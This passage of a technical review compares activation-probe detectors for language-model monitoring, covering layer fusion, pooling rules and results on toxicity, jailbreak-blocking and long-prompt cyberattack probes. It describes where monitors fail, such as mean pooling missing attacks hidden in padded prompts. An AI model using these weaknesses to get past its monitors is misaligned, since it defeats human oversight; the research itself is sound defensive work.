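| Linear regression | 0.783 | 0.669 | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.887 | 0.907 |
| Logistic regression | 0.564 | 0.731 | 0.609 | 0.683 | 0.872 | 0.907 |
| RFM | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.566 | 0.686 | 0.881 | 0.909 |
| **All layers** | | | | | | |
| Linear, then linear | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.687 | 0.754 | 0.884 | 0.906 |
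| Logistic, then logistic | 0.720 | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.729 | 0.874 | 0.907 |
| Linear, then RFM | 0.747 | 0.738 | 0.729 | 0.749 | 0.866 | 0.899 |
| RFM, then linear | 0.815 | 0.847 | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| RFM, then RFM | 0.689 | 0.833 | 0.722 | 0.751 | 0.870 | 0.898 |

On AgentHarm, single-layer linear regression scored 0.669 on the 70B model, compared with 0.783 on the 8B model. Stacking the same kind of classifier raised the 70B score to 0.825. Linear classifiers could evidently detect the concept somewhere in the larger model, so the low single-layer score probably reflects a bad choice of layer or penalty, which would affect a stack less.

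The two tables cover 13 combinations of model and task. Detectors made only of linear or logistic regressions came first in four, and RFM directions with a linear second stage came first in five. In nine of the 13, then, the winning detector computed weighted sums of activations once trained. Many of the leads are tiny, especially on TruthGen, where all eight detectors on the 70B model scored between 0.898 and 0.909.

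The comparison between one layer and many has a different problem on HaluEval's general queries. The team trained the first stage on factual questions but drew the validation and test texts from the general queries, so the second stage learned from labelled texts like those in the test set. Some of the apparent benefit of reading more layers may have come from those labels.

The team emphasized a different comparison, between detectors built on activations and language models that judge the text directly. On Gemma, linear regression at both stages beat GPT-4o's judgements on five of the seven tasks, and "RFM, then linear" beat them on the same five, so the advantage of reading activations over asking a model didn't depend on the RFM. (GPT-4o's scores on the two HaluEval tasks are identical to the last digit, so one of them is probably a copying error.)

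### ToxicChat and the second stage

An RFM in the second stage helped most clearly on ToxicChat with Llama-3.1-8B, where it raised F1 from 0.687 to 0.729 with linear first-stage classifiers and from 0.645 to 0.722 with RFM ones. Using an RFM in the first stage did not help, and on a single layer the RFM scored lowest of the three methods, at 0.566.

The accuracies complicate this result. With a linear first stage, the linear second stage was right on 96.19% of messages and the RFM second stage on 96.23%, so they made almost the same number of errors. F1 can still differ, because it rewards correct flags and ignores correct passes:

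F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + errors)

Solving for the number of correctly flagged messages gives about 4.2 per 100 with the linear second stage and 5.1 with the RFM. The RFM version caught more toxic messages but also raised more false alarms. Lowering the linear version's threshold might have had the same effect. AUROC would show whether the RFM ranked the messages better, but the preprint reports only F1 and accuracy for detection.

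With an RFM first stage, the RFM second stage also improved accuracy, from 95.86% to 96.12%, so a different threshold is less likely to explain the whole improvement in that case.

The benefit did not carry over to the larger model. On ToxicChat with Llama-3.3-70B, linear regression at both stages scored 0.754 and RFM at both stages scored 0.751, which is a tie given the reported standard errors of 0.007 and 0.015. Only ToxicChat-T5-Large, a classifier that its developers trained specifically for this benchmark, scored higher, at 0.772.

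### Why logistic regression scored so low

On a single layer, logistic regression averaged about 0.59 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.60 on Gemma, while linear regression averaged 0.73 and 0.70. Both methods produce linear probes, yet the gap between them is several times larger than any average gap between linear regression and the RFM. A study that used logistic regression as its only linear baseline would therefore have made the RFM look far better.

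Most of the gap disappears when the methods are compared on accuracy instead of F1. Across the seven tasks on Gemma, mean accuracy was 76.6% for single-layer logistic regression and 77.1% for linear regression, again by our arithmetic. Nearly all the difference in F1 comes from FAVA and HaluEval's general queries. On the other five tasks, logistic regression had the higher mean F1, 0.762 compared with 0.747.

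In the extreme case, FAVA, logistic regression had an accuracy of 53.3% and an F1 of 0.053, while linear regression had 54.3% and 0.508. Neither was much better than guessing. By the formula above, logistic regression correctly flagged about 1 passage in 100, and linear regression about 24 in 100. Logistic regression labeled almost every passage clean, which suggests that its threshold was badly placed for these texts.

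The same may be true of AgentHarm on Llama-3.1-8B, where logistic regression scored 0.564 and linear regression 0.783. If half the prompts are harmful, then out of every 100 prompts, logistic regression missed about 28 harmful ones and raised about 7 false alarms, while linear regression made about 11 errors of each kind. But logistic regression also made many more errors in total, and the threshold may not account for all of the extra ones.

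Tuning is another possible cause. The team tried 30 combinations of six kernel widths and five penalties for the RFM, and 11 penalties for linear regression. They left logistic regression at its software library's defaults, except for allowing more optimisation steps in the second stage, so its penalty was the same at every layer regardless of the scale of the activations. The number of eigenvectors for the RFM also varied by task, from one for ToxicChat to six for HaluEval-Wild.

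The team also fitted every direction without a constant term, because they found that a constant made the directions worse for steering. They then added a constant to turn each direction into a detector. This is an unusual way to train a linear probe. Forcing the boundary through the origin can tilt the direction when the activations are not centred there, and this could hurt some methods more than others.

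These causes would produce different results. If thresholds were the main problem, the two linear methods would have similar AUROCs. If poor tuning were the main problem, the gap would shrink once logistic regression was tuned over a range of penalties. There was almost no gap on Llama-3.3-70B, where the single-layer averages over three tasks were 0.774 for logistic regression and 0.770 for linear regression.

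### An independent test on corporate reports

In August 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* compared RFM concept vectors with linear probes on sentences from company reports and news. Three experts had labelled each sentence for whether it concerned environmental, social or governance matters, and each topic had 2,000 sentences. The study used four models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-4-31B, for a total of 12 combinations of model and topic.

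With the same 1,000 training sentences and 500 test sentences, the linear probe was more accurate than the top RFM vector in all 12 combinations. Its lead averaged 4.3 percentage points, ranged from 0.6 to 9.2, and was statistically significant in five combinations after correction for multiple comparisons. The probe's AUROC was also higher by 0.032 on average (my calculation), although the RFM led by 0.002 in one combination. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, badly placed thresholds can't fully explain the probe's advantage.

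But the linear probe in this test was a full stack, with a second-stage logistic regression that learned how to weight the layers. For the RFM, the study instead measured the cosine between each layer's activation and that layer's concept vector, then averaged the cosines with equal weights, so layers where the concept is hard to read counted as much as the best ones. The result shows that a trained linear stack beats a plain average of RFM projections, a weaker detector than the one Belkin and Radhakrishnan's team proposed. Training the same second stage on the RFM projections would have made a fairer comparison.

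In ten of the 12 combinations, the probe and the RFM also used different prompts around each sentence, such as a question asking whether the text discusses governance. The probe could pool activations over all tokens, while the RFM used only the last. A further experiment on governance removed both differences by giving the two methods the same prompts and last-token activations. Across seven prompts and three models, the probe was more accurate than the top RFM vector in 20 of 21 cases, by 4.5 points on average.

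The RFM's accuracy varied by 8 to 9 points across the seven prompts, compared with 3 to 5 for the probe. With the bare sentence and no question, the probe led by an average of 6.3 points. With the prompt that worked best for the RFM on two of the three models, the probe led by 2.1. One possible reason is that the second stage can learn to ignore layers where a poor prompt leaves the concept weakly represented, while an equal-weight average can't.

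Averaging the scores of the top five RFM eigenvectors gave lower accuracy than using the first alone in nine of the 12 combinations. On governance, even logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs had a higher AUROC (0.894) than any RFM configuration, though it trained on 1,600 sentences at a time instead of 1,000. In nine of the 12 combinations, the linear probe trained on 250 sentences matched or exceeded the accuracy of the top RFM vector trained on 1,000.

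The study also tested whether the scores could measure how much of a text concerns a topic, using artificial ten-sentence paragraphs that varied in how many sentences were about the topic. The scores of a mean-pooled linear probe had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93 with that number, compared with 0.41 to 0.83 for the five-vector RFM average. Pooling explains part of this difference. A probe with the pooling rule that had worked best on single sentences, often the last token or the maximum, beat the RFM in only seven of the 12 combinations.

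The study recommends the linear probe for detecting one concept when labelled texts are available. RFM vectors may be more useful for steering, although the evidence for that also depends on the task. Belkin and Radhakrishnan's team found that RFM directions worked best overall for steering models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript. For translating English into Mandarin, German or Spanish, directions from linear regression, logistic regression and difference-in-means worked about as well as RFM directions.

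## What does combining layers add to one well-chosen layer?

Combining layers adds little to a linear probe on a well-chosen layer. In the most direct comparison, linear probes that used every layer had nearly the same AUROC as linear probes that used one layer about 80% of the way through the model. Combining layers helps more when the single layer is a poor choice, and it may help more at the very low false-positive rates required in production monitoring. Anthropic found that a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let fewer jailbreaks through than probes on fewer layers.

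### Why layers mostly repeat one another

Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the activation after layer k is

hₖ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and uₖ is the output of layer k. Whatever layer 10 wrote is still part of the sum at layer 32, unless a later layer cancels it. One late layer may therefore be enough.

A linear probe on layer 32 applies the same weights to every term in this sum, while a linear probe on all 32 layers can weight each term differently. Let wₖ be the weights that the all-layer probe gives to hₖ. The output of layer 10 is part of every activation from layer 10 onwards, so its total weights are w₁₀ + w₁₁ + … + w₃₂. The total weights for the output of layer 30 are w₃₀ + w₃₁ + w₃₂.

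Combining layers can extract more than the best single layer only if no single layer holds all the evidence in a form the probe can read. Suppose layer 10 writes evidence of slurs along some direction, and layer 25 reuses that direction for something unrelated. A probe on layer 32 receives a mixture of the two. A probe on all layers can separate them, but a probe on layer 20 also works, because the direction has not been reused yet. No single layer would hold all the evidence if the model overwrote its evidence of slurs before computing that a polite-sounding sentence was a threat.

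Combining layers has two other possible advantages. Different layers may make different mistakes, which would partly cancel out. And someone who uses every layer doesn't have to find the best one.

### Formulas for combining layers

The table shows some ways to combine layers other than stacking, with parameter counts for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation.

| Method | Score | Parameters | Linear in the activations? |
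|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | w·hₖ + b | 4,097 | yes |
| Concatenation | w₁·h₁ + … + w₃₂·h₃₂ + b | 131,073 | yes |
| Averaging the scores | mean over layers of (wₖ·hₖ + bₖ) | 131,104 | yes |
| Scalar mixing | w·(s₁h₁ + … + s₃₂h₃₂) + b | 4,129 | yes |
| Attention across layers | w·(a₁h₁ + … + a₃₂h₃₂) + b | 8,193 | no |

Concatenation joins the 32 activations end to end into one vector of 131,072 numbers. A linear classifier on this longer vector is still a linear probe. It computes a weighted sum of all the entries, which is the same as adding 32 linear scores, one from each activation.

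Averaging and concatenation give scores of the same form, so the two methods differ only in training. Averaging fits each layer's probe separately, while concatenation fits all the weights together and can therefore use one layer to subtract noise from another.

Scalar mixing learns one positive weight per layer, sₖ, which is the same for every text, and the 32 weights add up to 1. Tenney, Das and Pavlick used it in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) to see at what depth the language model BERT handles different kinds of grammatical information. Scalar mixing with a linear classifier on top has barely more parameters than a one-layer probe, but it must use the same direction w at every layer.

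In attention across layers, the mixing weights depend on the text. A simple version has a learned vector q and computes

aₖ = exp(q·hₖ) / (exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·h₃₂))

so the probe can rely on layer 12 for one text and layer 28 for another. That makes the score nonlinear. This version needs only 4,096 more parameters than a one-layer probe, but full-sized query, key and value matrices would add about 50 million. Suresh and colleagues proposed a probe of this general kind in 2025, called cross-layer attention probing (CLAP), to detect hallucinations.

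### How much averaging can remove

Suppose K layers give equally good scores. Each score is the right answer plus an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two layers have correlation r. The variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If the errors at different layers have a correlation of r = 0.9, averaging 32 layers leaves (1 + 31 × 0.9)/32, or about 90%, of a single layer's error variance. If the errors were independent, it would leave 1/32. At r = 0.9, averaging two layers leaves 95%, and adding more layers can't bring the variance below 90%, because all the layers share that part of the error.

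The next table converts this to AUROC for normally distributed scores, starting from layers that each have an AUROC of 0.90.

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left after averaging 32 layers | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.963 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 0.936 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.911 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.901 |

Neighbouring layers seem likely to be highly correlated because they share most of their content. All the layers also process the same text, so an ambiguous or mislabelled example can cause errors at every layer.

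The layers of a real model aren't equally good, so a plain average can perform worse than the better layer alone. For example, two layers might have the same gap between the class averages, but one has error variance 1 and an AUROC of 0.90, while the other has error variance 4 and an AUROC of 0.74. If their errors have correlation 0.9, the average has variance (1 + 4 + 2 × 1.8)/4 = 2.15 and an AUROC of 0.81.

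The best weights for these two layers are about 1.57 and −0.57. The negative weight subtracts an estimate of the better layer's noise, obtained from the worse layer. This lowers the variance to 0.54 and raises the AUROC to 0.96. Concatenation and stacking can therefore do better than the formula for averaging allows. But noise subtraction depends on the correlations staying the same in new data, as it did for linear discriminant analysis, and the weights must be learned from labelled examples.

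### All layers against one good layer

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) compares one-layer and all-layer linear probes. The one-layer probe uses the layer at relative depth 0.8, which is layer 25 in a 32-layer model. The all-layer probe uses the concatenated activations from every layer. Both are logistic regressions on standardised activations.

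One group of tasks used multiple-choice trivia questions and six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The probe uses the activation just before the model answers to predict which option is correct. Each dataset supplied only 470 to 600 training questions. The table shows AUROC, averaged over the six models and three random seeds. C is the inverse of the penalty's strength, and the last row is the plain mean.

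| Dataset and number of options | One layer, C = 1 | All layers, C = 1 | All layers, C = 0.1 | All layers, C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, 2 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
| MMLU, 2 | 0.948 | 0.945 | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| SciQ, 2 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| TruthfulQA, 4 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
| MMLU, 4 | 0.934 | 0.935 | 0.939 | 0.942 |
| SciQ, 4 | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.983 |
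| Mean | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.935 | 0.937 |

The effective penalty differs between the one-layer and all-layer probes at the same C. If all 32 layers were exact copies, the all-layer probe could reproduce any one-layer probe by giving each copy 1/32 of the weight. That would make the sum of squared weights, and therefore the penalty, 32 times smaller. Matching the penalty on a one-layer probe at C = 1 would then require an all-layer probe at C of about 0.03, which lies between the last two columns. By that comparison, the extra layers add 0.001 to 0.003. Some of that gain could also come from tuning, since the one-layer probe has only one setting in this comparison.

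A linear probe on concatenated layers, with 131,073 parameters fitted to about 500 questions, does no worse than a one-layer probe with 4,097. With a penalty on squared weights, a linear probe depends on the training texts only through the dot products between their activations. The dot product of two concatenated vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer. If the same texts are similar at each layer, the concatenated probe will be nearly the same classifier as a one-layer probe.

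The other relevant tasks concern safety. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, two datasets with many harmful requests. A separate classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the probes predict that label from activations averaged over the answer. For these tasks, Bakker and Louizos also tried an MLP with 64 hidden units.

| Probe | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
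|---|---|---|
| Linear, one layer | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| Linear, all layers | 0.961 | 0.892 |
| MLP, one layer | 0.925 | 0.835 |
| MLP, all layers | 0.847 | 0.729 |

The two linear probes are again level. Only about 6% of BeaverTails answers were unsafe, or 11 in a test set of 200, which is too few to detect differences of less than 0.01. The MLP did much worse when given all the layers, losing 0.078 and 0.106. For a 32-layer model with 4,096 entries per layer, the MLP's first layer grows from 262,000 weights to 8.4 million, with 600 training texts to fit them. Bakker and Louizos suggest that the larger input may need different regularisation, but they didn't test this. The losses probably come from fitting too large a classifier to too little data, so the two MLPs alone are poor evidence that extra layers do harm.

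The one-layer probe may have had a small advantage because Bakker and Louizos justify its depth, 0.8, with charts of test AUROC at each depth, although they describe it as fixed in advance. Those charts also show that all-layer probes help on trivia mainly in comparison with shallow layers.

The paper's main method uses a different kind of probe, and its results show how easily an improvement from another change can be mistaken for a benefit of using more layers. The probe replaces each activation with its angles to several hundred stored training examples, called anchors, and fits a linear classifier to the angles. The angles are nonlinear functions of the activation, so this resembles a kernel machine. One task was to predict, after 128 tokens of a written solution, whether a model would get a maths problem right. The standard one-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.779, and the anchored probe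 on all layers had 0.818. But an anchored probe on one layer had 0.816, so nearly all the improvement came from the anchors.

The split was similar when probes were trained on one trivia dataset and tested on another. Averaged over 12 pairs of datasets, the AUROC was 0.824 for the standard one-layer probe, 0.861 for the anchored one-layer probe and 0.870 for the anchored all-layer probe. The extra layers added about a fifth of the total gain. They might add more if each layer counted equally. Bakker and Louizos joined the raw activations without rescaling them, and activations tend to grow with depth, so the later layers probably dominated the angles.

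Combining layers helped linear regression more in the study of recursive feature machines, but those detectors also needed thresholds to be set, and some of the single-layer baselines looked badly tuned.

### Anthropic's all-layer probe

The strongest evidence for reading every layer comes from a system that blocks jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4 gives harmful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe reads the concatenated activations of all layers and produces a score at every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

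The training labels apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation often begins like a harmless one, so an ordinary loss would penalize the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over a sliding window of 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(average score). Positions with low average scores then add almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation adds a lot. Both changes lowered the success rate of attacks, and the combination worked best.

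They tested the probes on about 7,000 conversations in which human testers tried to extract harmful information. None of these testers' work was in the training data. They set each probe's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and more succeeded against every probe that used fewer.

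This result and the near-ties that Bakker and Louizos found can both hold, because the two studies use different metrics. Suppose a one-layer probe has normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.990, and reading all the layers removes 10% of the error variance. The AUROC rises only to 0.993, while recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rises from 58% to 64%. A tie in AUROC on a few hundred texts can't rule out a gain in recall of that size.

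The test data also differ. Attackers search for texts that a detector misses, and evidence of harm might be clear at different layers for different disguises. Cunningham and colleagues also had a far larger training set, which makes it easier to learn useful weights for every layer. Someone deciding whether to read every layer would need a comparison with a probe on one carefully chosen layer, with its own tuned penalty. The paper doesn't describe such tuning, so it's less clear how good the alternatives were. The result supports using all layers in a monitor like theirs, but it doesn't measure the gain over the best single layer.

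A further experiment fits the calculation about correlated errors. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's score with that of a separate language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they had trained as a classifier. The pair did substantially better than either detector alone. Combining two separate language models of different sizes helped only modestly. On the attack conversations, the probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's than the two language models' scores had with each other. (They chose the mixing weight on the test set, but equal weights were nearly as good.)

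By the formula for the variance of an average, adding one equally good detector whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 removes 25% of the error variance. Adding 31 layers whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 removes about 10%. A second detector of a different kind may therefore help more than additional layers of the same model.

### When one layer is a risky choice

The last layer is a common but poor default. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested linear probes at every layer of seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on a task about truth. The best layer was always 64% to 80% of the way through the model. With 100,000 labelled examples, moving from the last layer to the best one lowered the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085. Even the smallest of these gains is several times what Bakker and Louizos got by going from one good layer to all of them.

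A layer that suits one concept may not suit another. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes for four concepts at every layer of two small models and looked for the layer where the average score of positive examples rises most steeply.

| Model | Layers | Steepest rise for toxicity | Steepest rise for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | layer 22 | layer 14 |
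| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | layer 14 | layer 1 |

Toxicity emerges near the end of both Gemma and Llama. Truthfulness emerges in the middle of one and at the start of the other, so copying the relative depth from Gemma to Llama could put a probe half the network away from the right layer. Intuition is also unreliable, since sentiment consolidated late in Gemma even though Palit and colleagues introduce it as an early-layer signal. For their fourth concept, multi-step reasoning, the average score in Gemma fell below its starting level between layers 6 and 14, then recovered at layer 15.

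A steep rise in the score doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy, though, partly because activations grow with depth. The result for truthfulness in Llama is especially uncertain because the average score at layer 1 was only 0.11, compared with 0.43 for toxicity at layer 14.

The direction that represents a concept also changes with depth. Henry (2026) measured this in *Geometric Evolution Maps* for 17 concepts in each of 29 models. He computed the difference in means at each layer and divided the layers into regions around each peak in class separation. A concept had 2.2 regions per model on average, so a typical region covers a little under half the network. The paper first appeared in May 2026, and a revision in August withdrew several of its claims.

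The direction changed substantially between the first and last layers of a region. The cosine between the directions at those two layers averaged 0.285, where 1 would mean no change and 0 a right angle. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. With estimation noise alone, it would have been about 0.97.

A concept's direction can turn between layers without the model losing the concept. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so later layers can turn the direction just by adding more evidence along new ones. If the class averages differ by (1, 0) at one layer and later layers add (0, 3.4) to that difference, the cosine between the old and new directions is 1/√(1 + 3.4²) = 0.28, close to Henry's average. The original difference is still there, the classes are further apart, and a probe trained afresh at the later layer can use both components.

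Reusing one layer's weights at another fails. Scalar mixing with a linear classifier has this problem because it applies the same direction to every layer. Concatenation and stacking avoid it by learning a separate direction for each layer.

Henry first expected that the best layer to probe would be the one just after a direction stops turning. He compared that layer with the one where the classes separate most, scoring each layer's direction by how much removing it from the activations shrinks the separation. The layer after the turning did better in 341 of the 493 combinations. But against other layers at a similar depth, it did better in only 263, or 53%, which is no better than chance. Depth explains the advantage, so a builder doesn't need to track the turning to choose a layer. Because Henry tested directions by removing them rather than by using them to detect concepts in new texts,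 his results don't show how much detection would suffer at the worse layer.

To detect one concept in one model, the builder can pick the best layer on validation data. The choice is harder when the detector must work where the builder has no labels, such as on another model. Bakker and Louizos trained anchored probes on one model and applied them unchanged to others. For each new model, they chose among probes using only labels from the other available models. The table gives the AUROC on the new model.

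| Task | One layer, depth 0.8 | One layer, chosen by validation | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.851 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.836 |
| Maths, after 64 tokens | – | 0.783 | 0.749 |
| Maths, after 128 tokens | – | 0.785 | 0.780 |
| Maths, after 256 tokens | – | 0.784 | 0.767 |

Using every layer worked at least as well as using one chosen layer on the safety tasks, but worse on maths. Combining layers removed the need to choose one but didn't reliably improve the result.

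Fusion helped much more when the model changed after the probes were trained. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to tell unsafe prompts from harmless ones that resemble them, using Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They froze the probes, then fine-tuned the models on a few hundred examples that included refusals. On the 7B model, standard one-layer probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 in AUROC, depending on the kind of fine-tuning. Anchored one-layer probes lost 0.065 to 0.130, while anchored probes on six concatenated layers lost only 0.001 to 0.012. The anchors alone can't explain that stability, since they made the drop larger on a single layer.

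The one-layer figures are averages over probes at six layers, including any that the fine-tuning affected especially badly. One well-chosen layer might have performed nearly as well, but the builder would have had to choose it before seeing the new model. Bakker and Louizos didn't test an ordinary linear probe on the six concatenated layers, so it is unclear whether fusion gives the same protection without anchors.

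## What do probes that read whole sequences add, and does more training data favour them?

Probes that read every token help most when the evidence is a short passage in a very long text. In the Gemini study by Kramár and colleagues, a mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of cyberattack requests placed in very long prompts, while the three best designs trained only on short texts missed 2% to 5%. The advantage is smaller on ordinary datasets and varies between them. In a large study of falsehood detection, quadrupling the training examples improved almost every design, but on two of the three models the elaborate designs gained at most 0.007 AUROC more than the linear one.

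### From token scores to one score

Let xₜ be the activation at token t of a text with n tokens, and let sₜ = w·xₜ + b be a linear probe's score at that token. A pooling rule turns the n scores into a single score. McKenzie and colleagues tested most of the rules in this table.

| Pooling rule | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | sₙ |
| Mean | (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n |
| Maximum | the largest sₜ |
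| Rolling mean | the largest average of k consecutive scores |
| Moving average | the largest eₜ, where eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁ |
| Softmax | Σ aₜsₜ, with aₜ proportional to exp(sₜ/φ) |
| Attention | Σ aₜ(v·xₜ), with aₜ proportional to exp(q·xₜ) |

In the last two rows the weights aₜ add up to 1. Softmax pooling gives high-scoring tokens more weight, so it behaves like the maximum when φ is small and like the mean when φ is large. Attention pooling uses one learned vector, q, to set each token's weight and another, v, to set what the token contributes. A probe with several heads has a separate q and v for each head and adds up the results.

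The last-token rule works only if the language model has carried the evidence forward to the last token. Every activation contains some information from earlier tokens, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a study of forecasting models, describes that information as compressed and filtered.

Suppose that the scores of harmless tokens vary independently around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and that a harmful text differs only in having one telling token, which scores around 9. In a 1,000-token text, that token raises the mean score by only 0.01, which is hard to detect because the mean varies by about 0.03 between harmless texts. The maximum score still reveals the token, because the highest of 1,000 harmless tokens scores only about 2.2 on average.

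For attention, suppose q·xₜ is 8 higher at the telling token than at any other token. The telling token then gets exp(8), or about 3,000, times the weight of any other. The table shows what happens as the text grows.

| Tokens in the text | AUROC of the mean | AUROC of the maximum | Harmless texts with a maximum above 2 | Attention weight on the telling token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1% | 99.7% |
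| 1,000 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 74% | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.3% |

Taking the maximum token score ranks texts of the same length perfectly, but a threshold of 2 that works for ten-token texts flags every harmless text of a million tokens, because a longer text has more chances to produce one high score by accident. Attention pooling instead misses harmful texts when they are long. A token with 3,000 times the weight of each other token dominates the average among 1,000 tokens but has almost no effect on it among a million.

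The rolling mean is a compromise that suits passages better than single words. Averaging ten scores cuts the noise from 1 to 0.32, so a ten-token passage that scores around 2 throughout stands out more clearly than it would if the probe took the maximum score. But a single token at 9 raises the mean of its window only to about 0, barely above the highest window mean in a harmless 1,000-token text.

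Covariance pooling adds information about which features occur together. Suppose two features are each active on half the tokens. In one text they are active on the same tokens, and in another on different tokens. Both features have a mean of 0.5 in both texts, so no mean-pooled linear probe can distinguish the texts. The covariance of the two features is +0.25 in the first text and −0.25 in the second. For activation vectors, the covariance is a matrix:

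C = (1/n) Σ (gₜ − ḡ)(gₜ − ḡ)ᵀ

Here gₜ is the activation at token t, and ḡ is its average over the text. Builders usually compress each activation to a few dozen numbers before computing C. A linear classifier can then take entries of C, or combinations of them, as inputs.

A probe should be trained with the same pooling rule it will use afterwards. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) reports that AUROC fell when linear directions fitted at the last token were used to score every token and the maximum was taken. The study did not fit directions to all the tokens, so it shows that switching rules after training can lower AUROC but provides little evidence about maximum pooling itself.

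### Attention probes on ordinary datasets

*Attention Probes* (2025), by Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, compares attention, mean and last-token probes on two small Gemma models. It uses two collections of classification tasks. One includes news topics, banking questions, product reviews and jailbreak prompts, and the other comes from an earlier study that searched for neurons responding to particular features.

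Mean probes generally beat last-token probes on the first collection of datasets, but the reverse was true on the second. An attention probe with eight heads beat the mean probe on most datasets in the first collection, while one with a single head had mixed results. On the second collection, even the single-head probe beat the mean probe, but the eight-head probe was not clearly better than the last-token probe.

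That last result must come from training, because their attention probe can represent anything a last-token probe can. It also learns a weight for position, and if that weight is large enough, the probe uses only the last token.

The choice of optimiser also affected the results. Shabalin and Belrose trained the attention probes with AdamW and the simple probes with L-BFGS, a method that suits small smooth problems. When they trained the mean probes with AdamW too, the mean probes got worse and the eight-head probe did best on every dataset. Using AdamW for everything would therefore have overstated the benefit of attention. They conclude that attention probes mostly match whichever simple rule is better for the dataset, which still makes them useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which rule that is.

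*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* also reports little difference on safety labels when a probe reads ordinary activations from the model it was trained on. Attention pooling came close to mean pooling, both in AUROC and at low false-positive rates. With the paper's anchored features, attention pooling was clearly worse, and balancing the two classes in training didn't fix this.

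A side experiment by Kramár and colleagues, on public datasets and Gemma-2-9B, gives stronger evidence for attention. A ten-head attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.95 for the logistic regressions that Kantamneni and colleagues had fitted to the last token. Most of the difference came from a few datasets. On commonsense moral judgements, the attention probe scored 0.94 and logistic regression 0.83, while both scored 0.98 on recognising political news. Some of the gain may come from the MLP inside the attention probe.

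### Short training texts and very long test texts

The main experiment of Kramár and colleagues tests the situation in the worked example. They trained probes on 3,175 prompts, none of them long, using activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The short attacks were under 10,000 tokens. The test set also included prompts padded with whole code repositories, and the harmless padded prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers chose each probe's threshold on short validation prompts.

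They designed two new kinds of probe for this. MultiMax replaces attention weights with a maximum for each head:

score = max over t of (v₁·yₜ) + max over t of (v₂·yₜ) + …

where yₜ is the activation after a small MLP and each v belongs to one head. The rolling attention probe instead computes an attention-weighted average inside every window of ten tokens and takes the highest window.

All figures in the table are percentages. The last column is the study's average error rate over nine test sets, weighted most heavily towards false alarms on ordinary traffic.

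| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
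| Found by automated search | 9.7 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The first two rows show the effect of pooling most clearly, because both probes are linear at each token and learned their weights with mean pooling. Changing only how the scores are combined at test time cut the share of long attacks missed from 99% to 2%. The linear direction could therefore detect the attacks, but averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens had hidden them. The change also caused many more false alarms on long prompts, and it raised the false alarm rate on harmless conversations about security from 8% to 75%.

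The attention probe missed most long attacks and flagged no long harmless prompts, which is what dilution would produce. Training the same design on long prompts fixed the problem but multiplied the cost of training by 22. MultiMax missed almost nothing but had too many false alarms, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Rolling attention avoided both the high miss rate and the excess false alarms.

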